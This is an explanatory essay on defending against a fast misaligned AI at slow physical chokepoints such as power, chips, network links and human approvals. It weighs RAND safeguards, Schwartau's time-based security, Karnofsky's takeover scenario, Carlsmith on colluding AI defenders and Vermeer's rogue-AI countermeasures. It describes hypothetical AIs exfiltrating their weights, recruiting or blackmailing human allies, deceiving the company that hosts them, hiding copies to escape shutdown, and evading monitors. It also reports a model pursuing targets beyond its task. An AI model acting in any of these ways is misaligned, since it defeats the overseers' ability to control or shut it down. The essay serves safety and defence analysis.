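# Defending against a fast misaligned AI at slow physical chokepoints

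## A fast attacker, slow overseers and the physical things an AI needs

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. It can read, plan and act over the internet much faster than people can, so if people must approve every defensive action, they may approve the right one too late. If they instead let another AI act without their approval, they give serious power to a system that may make mistakes or turn against them. This is the speed-versus-oversight dilemma. One proposed solution is to defend at the points where the attacker has to wait for something physical, such as electricity, a delivery of chips or a technician with a key, because people may be fast enough to respond there.

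Suppose that at two in the morning, monitoring software at a large data centre reports that an AI system there has begun sending very large files to an outside address. The files might be a customer's backup, or they might be the system's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model somewhere else. Somebody has to decide whether to disconnect the site.

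Suppose a person must approve the disconnection. The engineer on call reads the alert, doubts it because most alerts turn out to be nothing, and calls a manager with the authority to take thousands of customers offline. The manager asks what a false alarm would cost, and the engineer has to find out. This can take an hour even if everyone acts sensibly. If the transfer takes forty minutes, the AI no longer needs the building by the time the company disconnects it.

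Suppose instead that the company lets a defensive AI cut the connection itself. This is delegation, which means giving an AI authority to take defensive action without a person approving it first. The AI can cut the connection within seconds. But it will sometimes cut off a legitimate backup, and an attacker that has learned what triggers it can use it to shut down sites that people depend on. The defensive AI may also be misaligned. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, supposes for the sake of argument that AI systems across the world coordinate against people, including most of the systems that people are trying to use for help. If the defensive AI were one of those systems, it could leave the attacker's connection open.

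A mild version of the dilemma already exists in commercial products. OpenAI's statement *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warns that they will sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but when another company's software is calling the model directly, the task just stops. Interrupting a programming job does little harm, so OpenAI can tolerate far more false alarms than the operator of a data centre that serves hospitals.

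### Three ways of being fast

"Fast" can refer to any of three advantages an AI might have, and some help more than others when the AI has to wait for something.

An AI that thinks faster than a person can finish the same chain of reasoning in less time. It might do a week's planning in an hour. This helps a great deal when planning is holding up the work, but hardly at all when the work is waiting for a spare part to arrive by lorry.

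An AI system can also run as many copies at once. Karnofsky's essay, using a framework by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, estimates that whoever trained the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can do could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is simplified and assumes that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. It does not require any copy to think faster than a person. Extra copies help most with work that divides into separate pieces, such as searching for software flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in this search, had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel,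 588 of them previously unknown. Copies help much less with work whose steps must follow one another. They also need chips and electricity, which a defender might withhold.

Software can also log in, place an order, move money or copy a file in a fraction of the time a person takes to type the command. This advantage lasts until the first step that waits for a person or for a machine with moving parts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) discusses earlier scholars' propositions that cyber conflict moves at network speed at the tactical level, moves more slowly at the operational and strategic levels, and has ties to the physical world. A single command may take milliseconds, but a campaign to take over and hold something of value has many stages, some of which happen in offices and warehouses.

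### What an AI needs from the physical world

A physical chokepoint is a resource or step that an AI's plan requires, that people can withhold, and that faster thinking does little to speed up. A password that an AI needs does not count, even though people can withhold it, because a clever enough attacker may find a way around it in minutes. The table lists the main candidates and shows which part of each wait faster thinking can shorten.

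| Need | What faster thinking can shorten | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Finding spare capacity; preparing an application for a grid connection | Making transformers; building lines and power stations |
| Cooling | Moving work to machines with cooling to spare | Installing pumps and chillers |
| Chips | Designing them; finding existing ones to rent | Manufacture, which takes months and runs in a fixed order; shipping |
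| Network links | Finding another route or another provider | Laying cable; plugging back in a cable that somebody has pulled out |
| Buildings | Drawing up plans; finding premises to rent | Construction; moving in heavy equipment |
| Repair work | Diagnosing the fault; ordering the part | Getting a technician and the part to the machine |
| People who approve payments, shipments and entry | Preparing the paperwork; perhaps persuading or deceiving the approver | Office hours; second signatures; checks in person |

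Most of the slow entries concern getting something new. An AI running in a working data centre already has electricity, cooling and chips, and doesn't have to wait for them unless somebody cuts the supply or a part fails. Renting a server takes minutes because another company has already built the site. Controlling new supplies can therefore slow an AI's growth, but to stop one that is already running, people have to take away something it has. That is harder because they must first know where it is.

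An AI can also find ways to reduce how much it needs, which the table doesn't show. Cold Takes expects large numbers of AIs to research how to use computing power more efficiently, and so to run more copies on the same hardware. This wouldn't speed up the construction of power stations, but the AIs would get more out of the existing ones. A defender who relies on a shortage of chips has to allow for these savings, and nobody can predict how large they would be.

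A network link is probably the quickest thing in the table to withhold. OpenAI cut its most powerful models off from the internet in October 2026, when it resumed training them after a run of incidents with uncontrolled agents, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The company owned the models, controlled the training and could choose when to act, but someone trying to cut off copies on strangers' computers would have none of those advantages.

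Human approval is the least physical item in the table. A bank transfer that could go through in seconds takes two days only because a rule requires a person to look at it first. An AI that fools that person eliminates the wait. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an article on their research at the policy institute RAND, reply that persuasion may fail and that each attempt might be detected. They would also require several people to authorise an action together. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that human attackers have already beaten several of RAND's safeguards. Its example is the Stuxnet worm, which crossed an air gap, meaning that it reached computers kept off every network. This objection is weaker against the claim that a barrier delays an attacker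 than against the claim that it will hold, and only the delay matters for chokepoints.

### How capable current systems are

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a web page. OpenAI says such a model could cause severe harm if criminals misused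 it or if it took unauthorised actions of its own. The rating covers only what Astra can do, but OpenAI also tested how it behaves in a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

OpenAI has since given the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber and, in November, to both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model managed to attack a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved.

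The newest evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports median times and costs of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

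Those times are longer than much talk of "machine speed" suggests. A security team that noticed the intrusion in its first hour would have had the rest of a working day to respond to a typical run. But the median fell by nearly two thirds from one model to the next, so planning around fifteen hours would be rash. It is also unclear how much longer a real intrusion would take, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an error in the network's router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. A real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team at work, as AISI said in a passage quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

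Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also expects models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable ability during 2027. OpenAI's monitors can halt tasks only on OpenAI's own service, so they could not stop a model running on someone else's computer.

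None of these tests required a model to obtain electricity, replace a failed part or get a shipment through customs. The models worked on computers that people supplied and maintained. There is now strong evidence that AIs can act fast online, but it doesn't show how they would fare at the slow physical steps.

### Where the disagreement lies

People draw three different conclusions from these facts. The first is that physical delay gives people enough time to respond. Vermeer and Heitzenrater lean towards this view, arguing that safeguards built on physical and mathematical limits might "deny, delay, and expose" even a superintelligent attacker. The second is that only AI can stop AI. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) comes close to this view when it calls for "machine-speed" defence, but the firm is a US government contractor with a commercial interest in the answer.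 The third is that people must use the chokepoints before an AI escapes, because afterwards, as Cold Takes argues, it could find human allies to rent it property and servers that nobody else knows to shut down.

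## The case that physical delay gives people enough time

The most hopeful of these conclusions starts from Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis that even a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, faces limits that people can build defences around. They claim that each barrier would make the attacker use more time, computing power or energy, and would give people a better chance of noticing the attack, though they don't claim that anyone can build a perfect defence. Security engineers already treat human attackers this way. They write a threat model, a precise account of what the attacker can do, and then build on parts whose strength comes from mathematics or physics.

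The two researchers look for that strength in limits on computation, information and physical manipulation. Some problems take so many calculations that no computer could finish them. Some facts are missing from the available data, however long an AI studies it. Moving heavy things takes time and energy.

How much the limits on computation would hold back an AI depends on its task. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues against critics who expect these limits to keep AI weak. An AI can add computing power, and a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large reward. For example, a haulage firm may never find the best routes for a thousand lorries, but it can still beat its rivals with slightly better routes than theirs. So these limits probably won't stop an AI from planning well. They help defenders when an attacker has to solve one particular hard problem, such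 as breaking a code.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, uncertainty about individual atoms can soon make the movement of large objects unpredictable. More intelligence doesn't remove that uncertainty, so an AI with a design for a new machine might have to build it, test it and wait for the result. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin now expects the industry to create minds as intelligent as ours sooner or later, but she still thinks mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it.

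### Alice, Bob and AIvan

To show how defenders might use such limits, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. Alice scrambles the message with a key, a secret number, and Bob needs a key to unscramble it. The researchers then make AIvan steadily more capable, from an attacker that can find stored keys to one that can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob add protections in response.

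The first step is to move the keys offline, for instance onto a memory stick in a safe. AIvan could then search every connected computer in the world without finding them.

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals as it works, and somebody nearby with a sensitive receiver may be able to work out the key from them. Alice and Bob next shield the equipment by putting it inside a Faraday cage, a conducting metal enclosure that blocks the signals.

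AIvan might also attack the mathematics behind encryption. Much of today's encryption depends on the difficulty of problems such as factoring very large numbers, which a big enough quantum computer could do quickly. Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which depend on problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. But nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and an AI much better at mathematics than people might find a way to solve them quickly.

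Their last protection is the one-time pad, which has no shortcut for AIvan to find, however fast it thinks, because nothing it intercepts reveals the original message. Suppose the message is a single digit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. When Alice and Bob last met, they tossed a coin and agreed that heads means "reverse the digit" and tails means "leave it alone". AIvan intercepts a 1. Either the coin landed tails and Alice meant yes, or it landed heads and she meant no. Because the coin was fair, AIvan learns nothing from the digit about which she meant. A longer message needs one toss for every digit, and the list of tosses is the pad.

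This protection is inconvenient because the pad has to be as long as the message, truly random, and secret, Alice and Bob can never reuse any part of it, and somebody has to deliver it safely. One-time pads failed unexpectedly in the Second World War, as *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* acknowledges while proposing to confine an AI with one. In one case, Soviet printers working under pressure produced duplicate pages. The mathematics was sound, but the duplicates broke the rule against reuse, and American codebreakers used them to read some of the messages.

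With all these protections in place, AIvan can't work out the message by reasoning alone. It has to get into the room where Alice keeps the pad, or get somebody to bring the pad out, which RAND proposes to make harder by requiring multi-party authorisation. Stealing the pad takes time and may set off an alarm.

The example only concerns keeping a secret, though. An AI may be able to buy servers or hire a workforce without needing anybody's secret. To extend the argument to those plans, its supporters have to show that the plans also include slow physical work.

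### Lee on building an army

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, makes that argument about the most ambitious plan, building a military force that could overpower the world's governments. In the comments on an essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, he supposes that an AI has a trillion dollars and can do the remote work of a million people. Even then, he argues, it can't simply start building factories for killer robots. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The AI then has to recruit skilled workers, some of whom will work out what they are making and report it.

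Lee considers a remote Pacific island as an alternative. If nobody lives there, the AI has to build a port and an airport before it can start on the factories. Building these might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Secret workshops scattered around the world might produce plenty of small arms, but he thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment that needs bigger sites.

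Lee's view of how slowly machines spread comes partly from watching delivery robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Lee, he recalls visiting a university campus where small wheeled robots made by Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that they still needed some human labour, and that the profits were small. Solving these problems didn't require a scientific breakthrough, so a more intelligent designer might not have solved them quickly.

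Lee concludes that people should keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, instead of trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. One reader objected that this would mean giving up much of what AI and robotics could add to the economy. The objection is serious for the whole approach, because physical work delays an AI only while people or equipment outside its control do that work, and companies have a financial reason to hand the work to AI.

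### How much time faster thinking saves

A simple calculation shows how much these physical steps matter. Suppose a plan would take people *T* days, and a share *p* of that time goes on physical steps. An AI that thinks *s* times faster than people still spends *pT* days on the physical steps. The thinking and computer work would have taken people the other (1 − *p*)*T* days, and the AI finishes it in (1 − *p*)*T*/*s*. The whole plan therefore takes the AI

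*pT* + (1 − *p*)*T*/*s* days.

Suppose a plan would take people 100 days, and an AI thinks 100 times faster than they do. If 30% of the time is physical, the AI needs 30 days for the physical steps and 0.7 days for everything else, or 30.7 days in all. If only 1% is physical, it needs 1 day plus 0.99 days, or 1.99 days. The table gives the total in days for other speeds and physical shares.

| Physical share of a 100-day plan | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
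|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 30.7 | 30.07 |
| 10% | 19 | 10.9 | 10.09 |
| 1% | 10.9 | 1.99 | 1.10 |
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

This calculation is Amdahl's law, which programmers use to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. With a physical share of 30%, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people finishes only about fifteen hours before one that thinks a hundred times faster. However fast the AI thinks, the plan takes at least 30 days. This lower limit is the best reason to take physical delay seriously, because it depends on things people can find out, such as how long it takes to deliver an electrical transformer, and not on how fast a future AI will think, which nobody knows.

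The physical share measures time, which can be very different from effort. Lee points out that a robot may do 99% of a job and still need a person for the last 1%, and that if the job is at a mine in Chile, the person has to be there. If the nearest qualified person is three days away, a few minutes of work will delay the job by three days.

The share isn't fixed, however. When people build something, part of the "physical" time comes from bad planning, such as a crew standing idle because somebody forgot to order a part. An AI that ordered every part on the first day would avoid that delay. Testing can raise the share, because an AI that needs the result of an experiment to choose its next step has to wait for it, however fast the AI thinks. An estimate based on human projects could therefore be too high or too low.

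### When a delay is long enough

A month's delay helps only if people notice the attack and act within the month. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied this reasoning to computer networks, and his condition for a successful defence is

*P* > *D* + *R*.

*P* is the delay time, or how long the barrier holds up the attacker. *D* is the detection time, from the start of the attack until people learn of it. *R* is the response time, or how long people then need to decide what to do and stop the attack.

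Schwartau explains the condition with a robbery at a jewellery shop. An alarm reports the break-in after one second. The police take 20 seconds to analyse the call and 20 more to contact a car, which takes one to four minutes to arrive. The robbers assume a two-minute response, so detection and response together take 121 seconds. If the window breaks at the first blow, the delay time is zero and they have all 121 seconds to take what they want. If they need three minutes to get through the glass, the police arrive while the robbers are still outside.

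Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, use a closely related rule to protect nuclear sites. They compare the response time with the delay that remains after the first detection. The arithmetic is the same, since *P* > *D* + *R* can be written as *P* − *D* > *R*, but the Sandia version makes it clearer why the alarm should be in front of the barrier. A fence that holds an intruder up for ten minutes adds nothing to the remaining delay if all the sensors are inside it.

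Suppose a barrier delays an AI for 30 days and people need 5 days to respond. To succeed, they have to detect the attack before day 25. If they detect it on day 20, they finish responding on day 25, with 5 days to spare. If they detect it on day 28, they finish on day 33, 3 days after the AI has got through.

Together, the two formulas give a total of 1 + 99*p* days for a plan that takes people 100 days and an AI that thinks 100 times faster, where *p* is the plan's physical share. A 5-day response is too slow for any plan whose physical share is below about 4%, even if people detect the plan the moment it begins. If detection takes 20 days, the physical share has to be above about 24% for the same response to be in time. The intrusions that the AI Security Institute tested had no physical share, so physical delay would not have slowed them down.

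In an article on network defence, Schwartau called protection "unmeasurable" and advised defenders to speed up detection and reaction instead of relying on it. Nobody can say how many hours a password or firewall will last against an unknown attacker. Physical barriers are easier to measure, because people can time how long it takes to cut through a door or install a generator. These timings only cover methods that people have thought of, though, so defenders would be wise to plan for a shorter delay than they measured.

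Response time is easy to underestimate too. On 17 February 2014 the co-pilot of Ethiopian Airlines flight ET-702 hijacked the plane and landed it in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. He had told air traffic controllers about the hijacking, but the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it didn't operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, during lunch or at weekends. An AI that can choose when to attack could look for similar gaps, and a fast average response would give defenders little protection if the AI found one.

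### Plans with fewer or quicker physical steps

The 30% in the example describes a single plan. An attacker with fifty plans to choose from can pick one with a physical share of 1%, even if the average is 30%. Defenders therefore need to know the quickest plan that would do serious harm, and they may not have thought of it.

Readers of Lee's essay suggested several plans that would use existing buildings, vehicles and workers, so the AI would not have to build anything. It could earn money from remote work and pay people to do physical jobs. It could break into somebody's email and blackmail them. It could take over the software of an Amazon warehouse, where the staff pack and ship whatever the system lists. It could also send drivers to the wrong places through Google Maps.

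Lee answered that he had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones could lead to taking over the world. That reply is fair if the AI aims to defeat every army, but weaker if its aim is more modest. The reader who had proposed the warehouse and the maps replied that an AI might settle for influencing human affairs, for instance by making it harder for certain people to vote or reach a meeting. Lee accepted that unpredictable political effects were very possible, but considered them separate from human extinction. His argument is therefore good evidence that conquest by manufacturing would be slow, but it provides much less evidence about smaller harms.

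Defenders can also deliberately make more of an attack physical. Alice and Bob did this when they put their keys in a safe, and a power company could do it by requiring engineers to turn a switch by hand before a critical setting changes. This works for targets that people have identified, as long as the attacker can't get the same result another way.

An attacker can also save time by doing physical steps in parallel. If the 30 days of physical work consist of three separate ten-day jobs, three crews can do them at once and the plan takes 10.7 days instead of 30.7. With a 5-day response, people would then have to detect the plan before day 5.7. The delay therefore depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Some chains are hard to shorten. For example, a crew can't install machinery in a building that doesn't exist yet. Working in parallel also requires more crews, suppliers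 and deliveries, any of which might expose the plan.

Existing factories could shorten the chain further. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agrees that the physical world would limit a superintelligent AI at some point, but expects the limit to be brief. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with him, he thinks such systems would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months. Car factories already handle components similar to those in robots, and he compares converting them to how countries switched civilian factories to military production in wartime. Unskilled workers might do some of the work at first, with an AI coaching them.

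Kokotajlo and Lee disagree partly about engineering and partly about whether people would cooperate. Lee imagines a secret project that officials shut down once they discover it. Nobody could convert the world's car factories in secret, but the AI wouldn't need secrecy if owners and governments wanted the robots. People would notice the work on the first day and see no reason to stop it. In Schwartau's terms, detection time lasts until somebody recognises the work as part of an attack, which could be after the factories have finished.

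The same problem arises with any slow step that looks like ordinary business. Suppose 27 of the 30 days go on renting a warehouse, ordering computers and waiting for an electrician, which nobody has reason to object to. If people first become suspicious on day 27, only 3 days remain, which isn't enough for a 5-day response. An AI might not even have to arrange the slow steps. Companies are building data centres and robots for their own reasons, and the AI could behave well until they had finished.

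Attribution can also use up time. In a RAND exercise, players advised the US President about a cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were already spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The exercise illustrates how people can detect an attack on the first day and still not know for a week what kind of response it calls for. It doesn't measure how long attribution takes, because the organisers wrote the week's delay into the scenario.

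### Objections to RAND's safeguards

The response to RAND on the Effective Altruism Forum focuses on the barriers themselves. Its Stuxnet example is a problem even for a defence that aims only at delay. The worm could cross the air gap only when people carried it on removable drives, but the version that appeared in June 2009 was not publicly discovered for about a year. Even a barrier that delayed it for months would have failed Schwartau's condition.

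RAND can answer that an air gap was meant to be one protection among several. If the operators of an isolated network also inspect every drive and monitor the machinery with independent instruments, they have more chances to catch an intruder. This is reasonable, but the defence then depends on the inspections, and a safeguard's record against human attackers is only a rough guide to how well it would work against a more capable attacker.

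The Forum author also doubts that limiting bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, would achieve much, since an AI may need to send very little. How much it helps depends on what the defenders are trying to stop. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the only link out of the building carries one megabit per second. Copying the weights would take about 93 days, giving people plenty of time to notice, but a thousand-character message to an accomplice would get through in less than a hundredth of a second. A slow link is therefore a good barrier against the theft of a large model but almost useless against short messages, which operators can stop only by inspecting the traffic or cutting the link.

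Defenders may also lack the time to prepare their safeguards. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want engineers to evaluate the safeguards thoroughly and repeatedly, and the Forum author fears that this could take years. That would be too long if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months. RAND's researchers suggest that many existing safeguards against human spies might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI, which would leave less to build. Those safeguards are ready now, but people have already beaten them. Engineers could redesign them and test them against a much stronger attacker, but that work may finish too late.

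How serious this is depends on how much needs protecting. The Forum post's list of things to harden includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars. These belong to thousands of owners, many of whom have never considered AI a threat. According to the post, encryption would also not help against a weapon based on new science. RAND's approach looks practical for a few especially dangerous places whose owners are willing to act, but much less practical for everything an AI could use to cause harm.

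Despite these doubts, the Forum author sees one big advantage in defending the targets. Careful training by one company offers no protection against a model built by a careless company, or an open model whose safety training a criminal has removed. A barrier around a laboratory or a power station works regardless of who built the AI or what its goals are, so physical barriers are worth having even for people who expect developers to solve most of the problem at the source.

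Schwartau's condition also assumes that the response will work. Police who reach a jewellery shop in time can arrest the robbers, but people who discover an AI's copies in one building may leave others running elsewhere. In a separate 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to provide a reliable way to counter a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Thirty days' warning at a factory might therefore be enough to save the factory but still leave the AI free to try somewhere else.

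## The case that only AI can stop AI, and the case for acting earlier

The case for physical delay assumes that people will recognise an attack in time. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, doubts that people could count on this against a superintelligence. He worries about superhuman strategies, which are plans for gaining power that people could not have come up with themselves, or could not recognise as dangerous while an AI was carrying them out.

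Schwartau's condition would be hard to apply to such plans, because people wouldn't know how long their barriers would hold or when they would recognise the attack. They could see every step and still recognise the attack too late, just as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster sees every move but finds out only ten moves later which one lost the game.

### Carlsmith's hypothesis

This worry leads to the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take over the world against any opposition. An agent here is an AI that makes plans and acts on them to reach a goal. Carlsmith has called this worryingly plausible, but he doesn't consider it certain. People might be able to stop such an agent with help from less capable AIs, AIs that aren't agents, or tools whose workings they can check. Defence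 may also be much easier than attack in some areas, such as encryption with a one-time pad.

Carlsmith makes a weaker claim in his 2025 essay. He still expects that people would need thinking of superhuman quality to block a superintelligence's plans, but he says many weaker or more specialised AIs could provide it by working together, perhaps with human help.

Physical chokepoints offer a partial answer to both versions, because people don't have to understand a plan to take away something it needs. Someone who can't follow a chess computer's strategy can still unplug it. But they have to know that there is a reason to unplug it and that no other copy is running elsewhere.

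### Defenders that could join the attacker

Suppose a government uses three superintelligent AIs to guard against a fourth. If the three together can always stop the fourth, it can't take over alone. But if all four cooperate, nobody can stop them. Adding a fifth AI would strengthen the defence against a single attacker, but it would also make the group more powerful if they all turned against people.

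Carlsmith calls it "extremely dicey" to rely on AIs that might secretly side with the AI they are guarding against. People could try to keep these AIs from cooperating, but superintelligent AIs might find ways to cooperate that people can't foresee or detect, which is the same difficulty that led people to use AI defenders.

Discovering the betrayal might not help much either. Carlsmith gives the example of an army whose AI starts to seize power during a war. The army may still be able to freeze the AI, but then the enemy could invade. A country that relied on AI to protect its power grid from hackers would face a similar choice.

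AIs might also fail to cooperate with each other. Carlsmith doubts that an AI fixing security flaws at a biology laboratory in Indonesia could realistically conspire with a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers. This is more reassuring if the two AIs come from different developers, because copies of a single model might all have the same unintended goal, and each could make a good guess at what the others would do.

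Carlsmith is more hopeful about using AI defenders early. *AI for AI safety*, another essay in his series, describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to improve people's defences greatly but could not yet overcome those defences and disempower humanity. People could use AIs in this range to prepare for more capable ones. It is hard to know when AIs have left the range, especially since an AI can be mediocre at most jobs and superhuman at one. The AI Security Institute expected no model released in 2026 to take over its hardened network, but two did.

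Even an imperfect barrier might influence what an AI decides to do. Carlsmith compares an AI to Bob, a man who wants your money now. If stealing it would take a long time, Bob may prefer a smaller sum that you offer him today. Physical delay could similarly deter an AI with short-term goals. It would do little to deter an AI willing to wait years, and Carlsmith thinks long-term goals are the most likely to lead to an attempted takeover. He concludes that by the time people build full superintelligence, they will probably also need to know how to control what it wants.

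### How AIs of human ability might escape shutdown

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity without superhuman strategies, by outnumbering it and gathering more resources. The several hundred million copies in his estimate would only be the start, because they could earn money and rent hardware to run billions more. He asks readers to imagine another planet with about as many people as ours, all highly skilled, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

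Karnofsky concedes that these AIs would have a weakness at first. If everyone realised what they were planning, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, and far fewer AIs would be left. The AIs would therefore need a safe place to run before they revealed themselves. He expects most of them would behave well until then, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. A few AIs might cause trouble, but he doesn't think this would make the whole world stop using AI.

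The AIs could get a safe place by recruiting human allies. They could deceive or blackmail people, or honestly promise to treat them well after a takeover. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. The AIs could also operate inside a company that already runs huge numbers of AIs. They could find flaws in the company's security and make it look as though they were all working on its projects while they used its servers for their own plans.

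Once they had a base, the AIs could use their earnings to buy more property and computing power. They could spread across several sites, some hidden on other people's hardware. Karnofsky compares a well-armed base to the many small countries that others hesitate to attack. People might know that the AIs there wanted independence and had broken some rules, but still disagree about how dangerous they were.

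The base could be much smaller than the data centre the AIs came from. If the computing power used for training can run 300 million copies for a year, one hundredth of it can run 3 million. So shutting down 99% of the servers might still leave an organisation larger than almost any company. But it would have lost most of its workforce and perhaps most of its income, and people would be looking for it.

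This plan avoids much of the delay Lee describes, because renting a building full of servers takes far less time than building the factories to equip an army. Lee's objections apply again once the AIs need weapons. Karnofsky answers that they might take control of existing military equipment or develop biological weapons, neither of which would require the huge factories Lee has in mind.

The weakest part of the argument is Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs all cooperate. If they had different goals, a few of those hundreds of millions might report the plan in the hope of a reward. Karnofsky answers the objection that rival AIs would keep each other in check by saying that the total strength of AIs compared with people is what matters. That is true if the AIs unite against people, but anyone raising the objection doubts that they would.

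He also doesn't think creating only a few AIs would be safer, because a single escaped AI could then make many copies of itself and would face little competition for server space.

### Sending specialised AI after a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what could be done after an escape like this has succeeded. The rogue AI in his scenario has spread around the world or is about to, threatens a catastrophe, and can keep running without human maintainers. He looks for global responses that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. He examines a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, and two kinds of specialised AI.

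The first kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy themselves onto computers worldwide and keep the processors busy with useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. They would have to break into computers, including ones the rogue AI was defending, and keep changing themselves to avoid removal. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. But the rogue AI might find and use the switch, so Vermeer suggests that people might decide to leave it out. Hospitals and power companies would then have no simple way to get their computers back.

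A hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This is more precise, but Vermeer suspects it may be impossible to make such an AI both effective and controllable. The rogue AI can try anything, so a hunter that has to obey restrictions may be too limited to beat it, but removing those restrictions could turn the hunter into a second rogue AI. People could still decide whether to release the hunter, but having them approve each of its actions would make it too slow. This is the same speed-versus-oversight dilemma that a company faces with its internet connection, but with much more at stake.

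The defenders might have a big advantage in computing power. A rogue AI may have to steal it from many separate devices, while the hunter could use entire data centres that its owners give it. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, if more computing power makes an AI more capable. The advantage would be much smaller in Karnofsky's story about deception inside a company, where the rogue AI would already be using a large data centre.

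Vermeer considers specialised AI more targeted than the other options and more likely to work, but he also calls it highly speculative. Nobody has built either kind and shown that it could defeat a rogue AI. He suggests that AI might be the best weapon available after a rogue AI has spread, but he doesn't show that it would be good enough, so his paper gives limited support to the view that only AI can stop AI. He recommends that governments plan their responses together before a crisis, and concludes that prevention is extremely important because there is no reliable remedy.

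### Controlling chips before anyone builds the dangerous system

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a plan for prevention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and monitor the chips it requires. The plan also uses a physical chokepoint, but inspectors would have to keep up with companies and governments, which take months to buy chips and build data centres, rather than with an AI.

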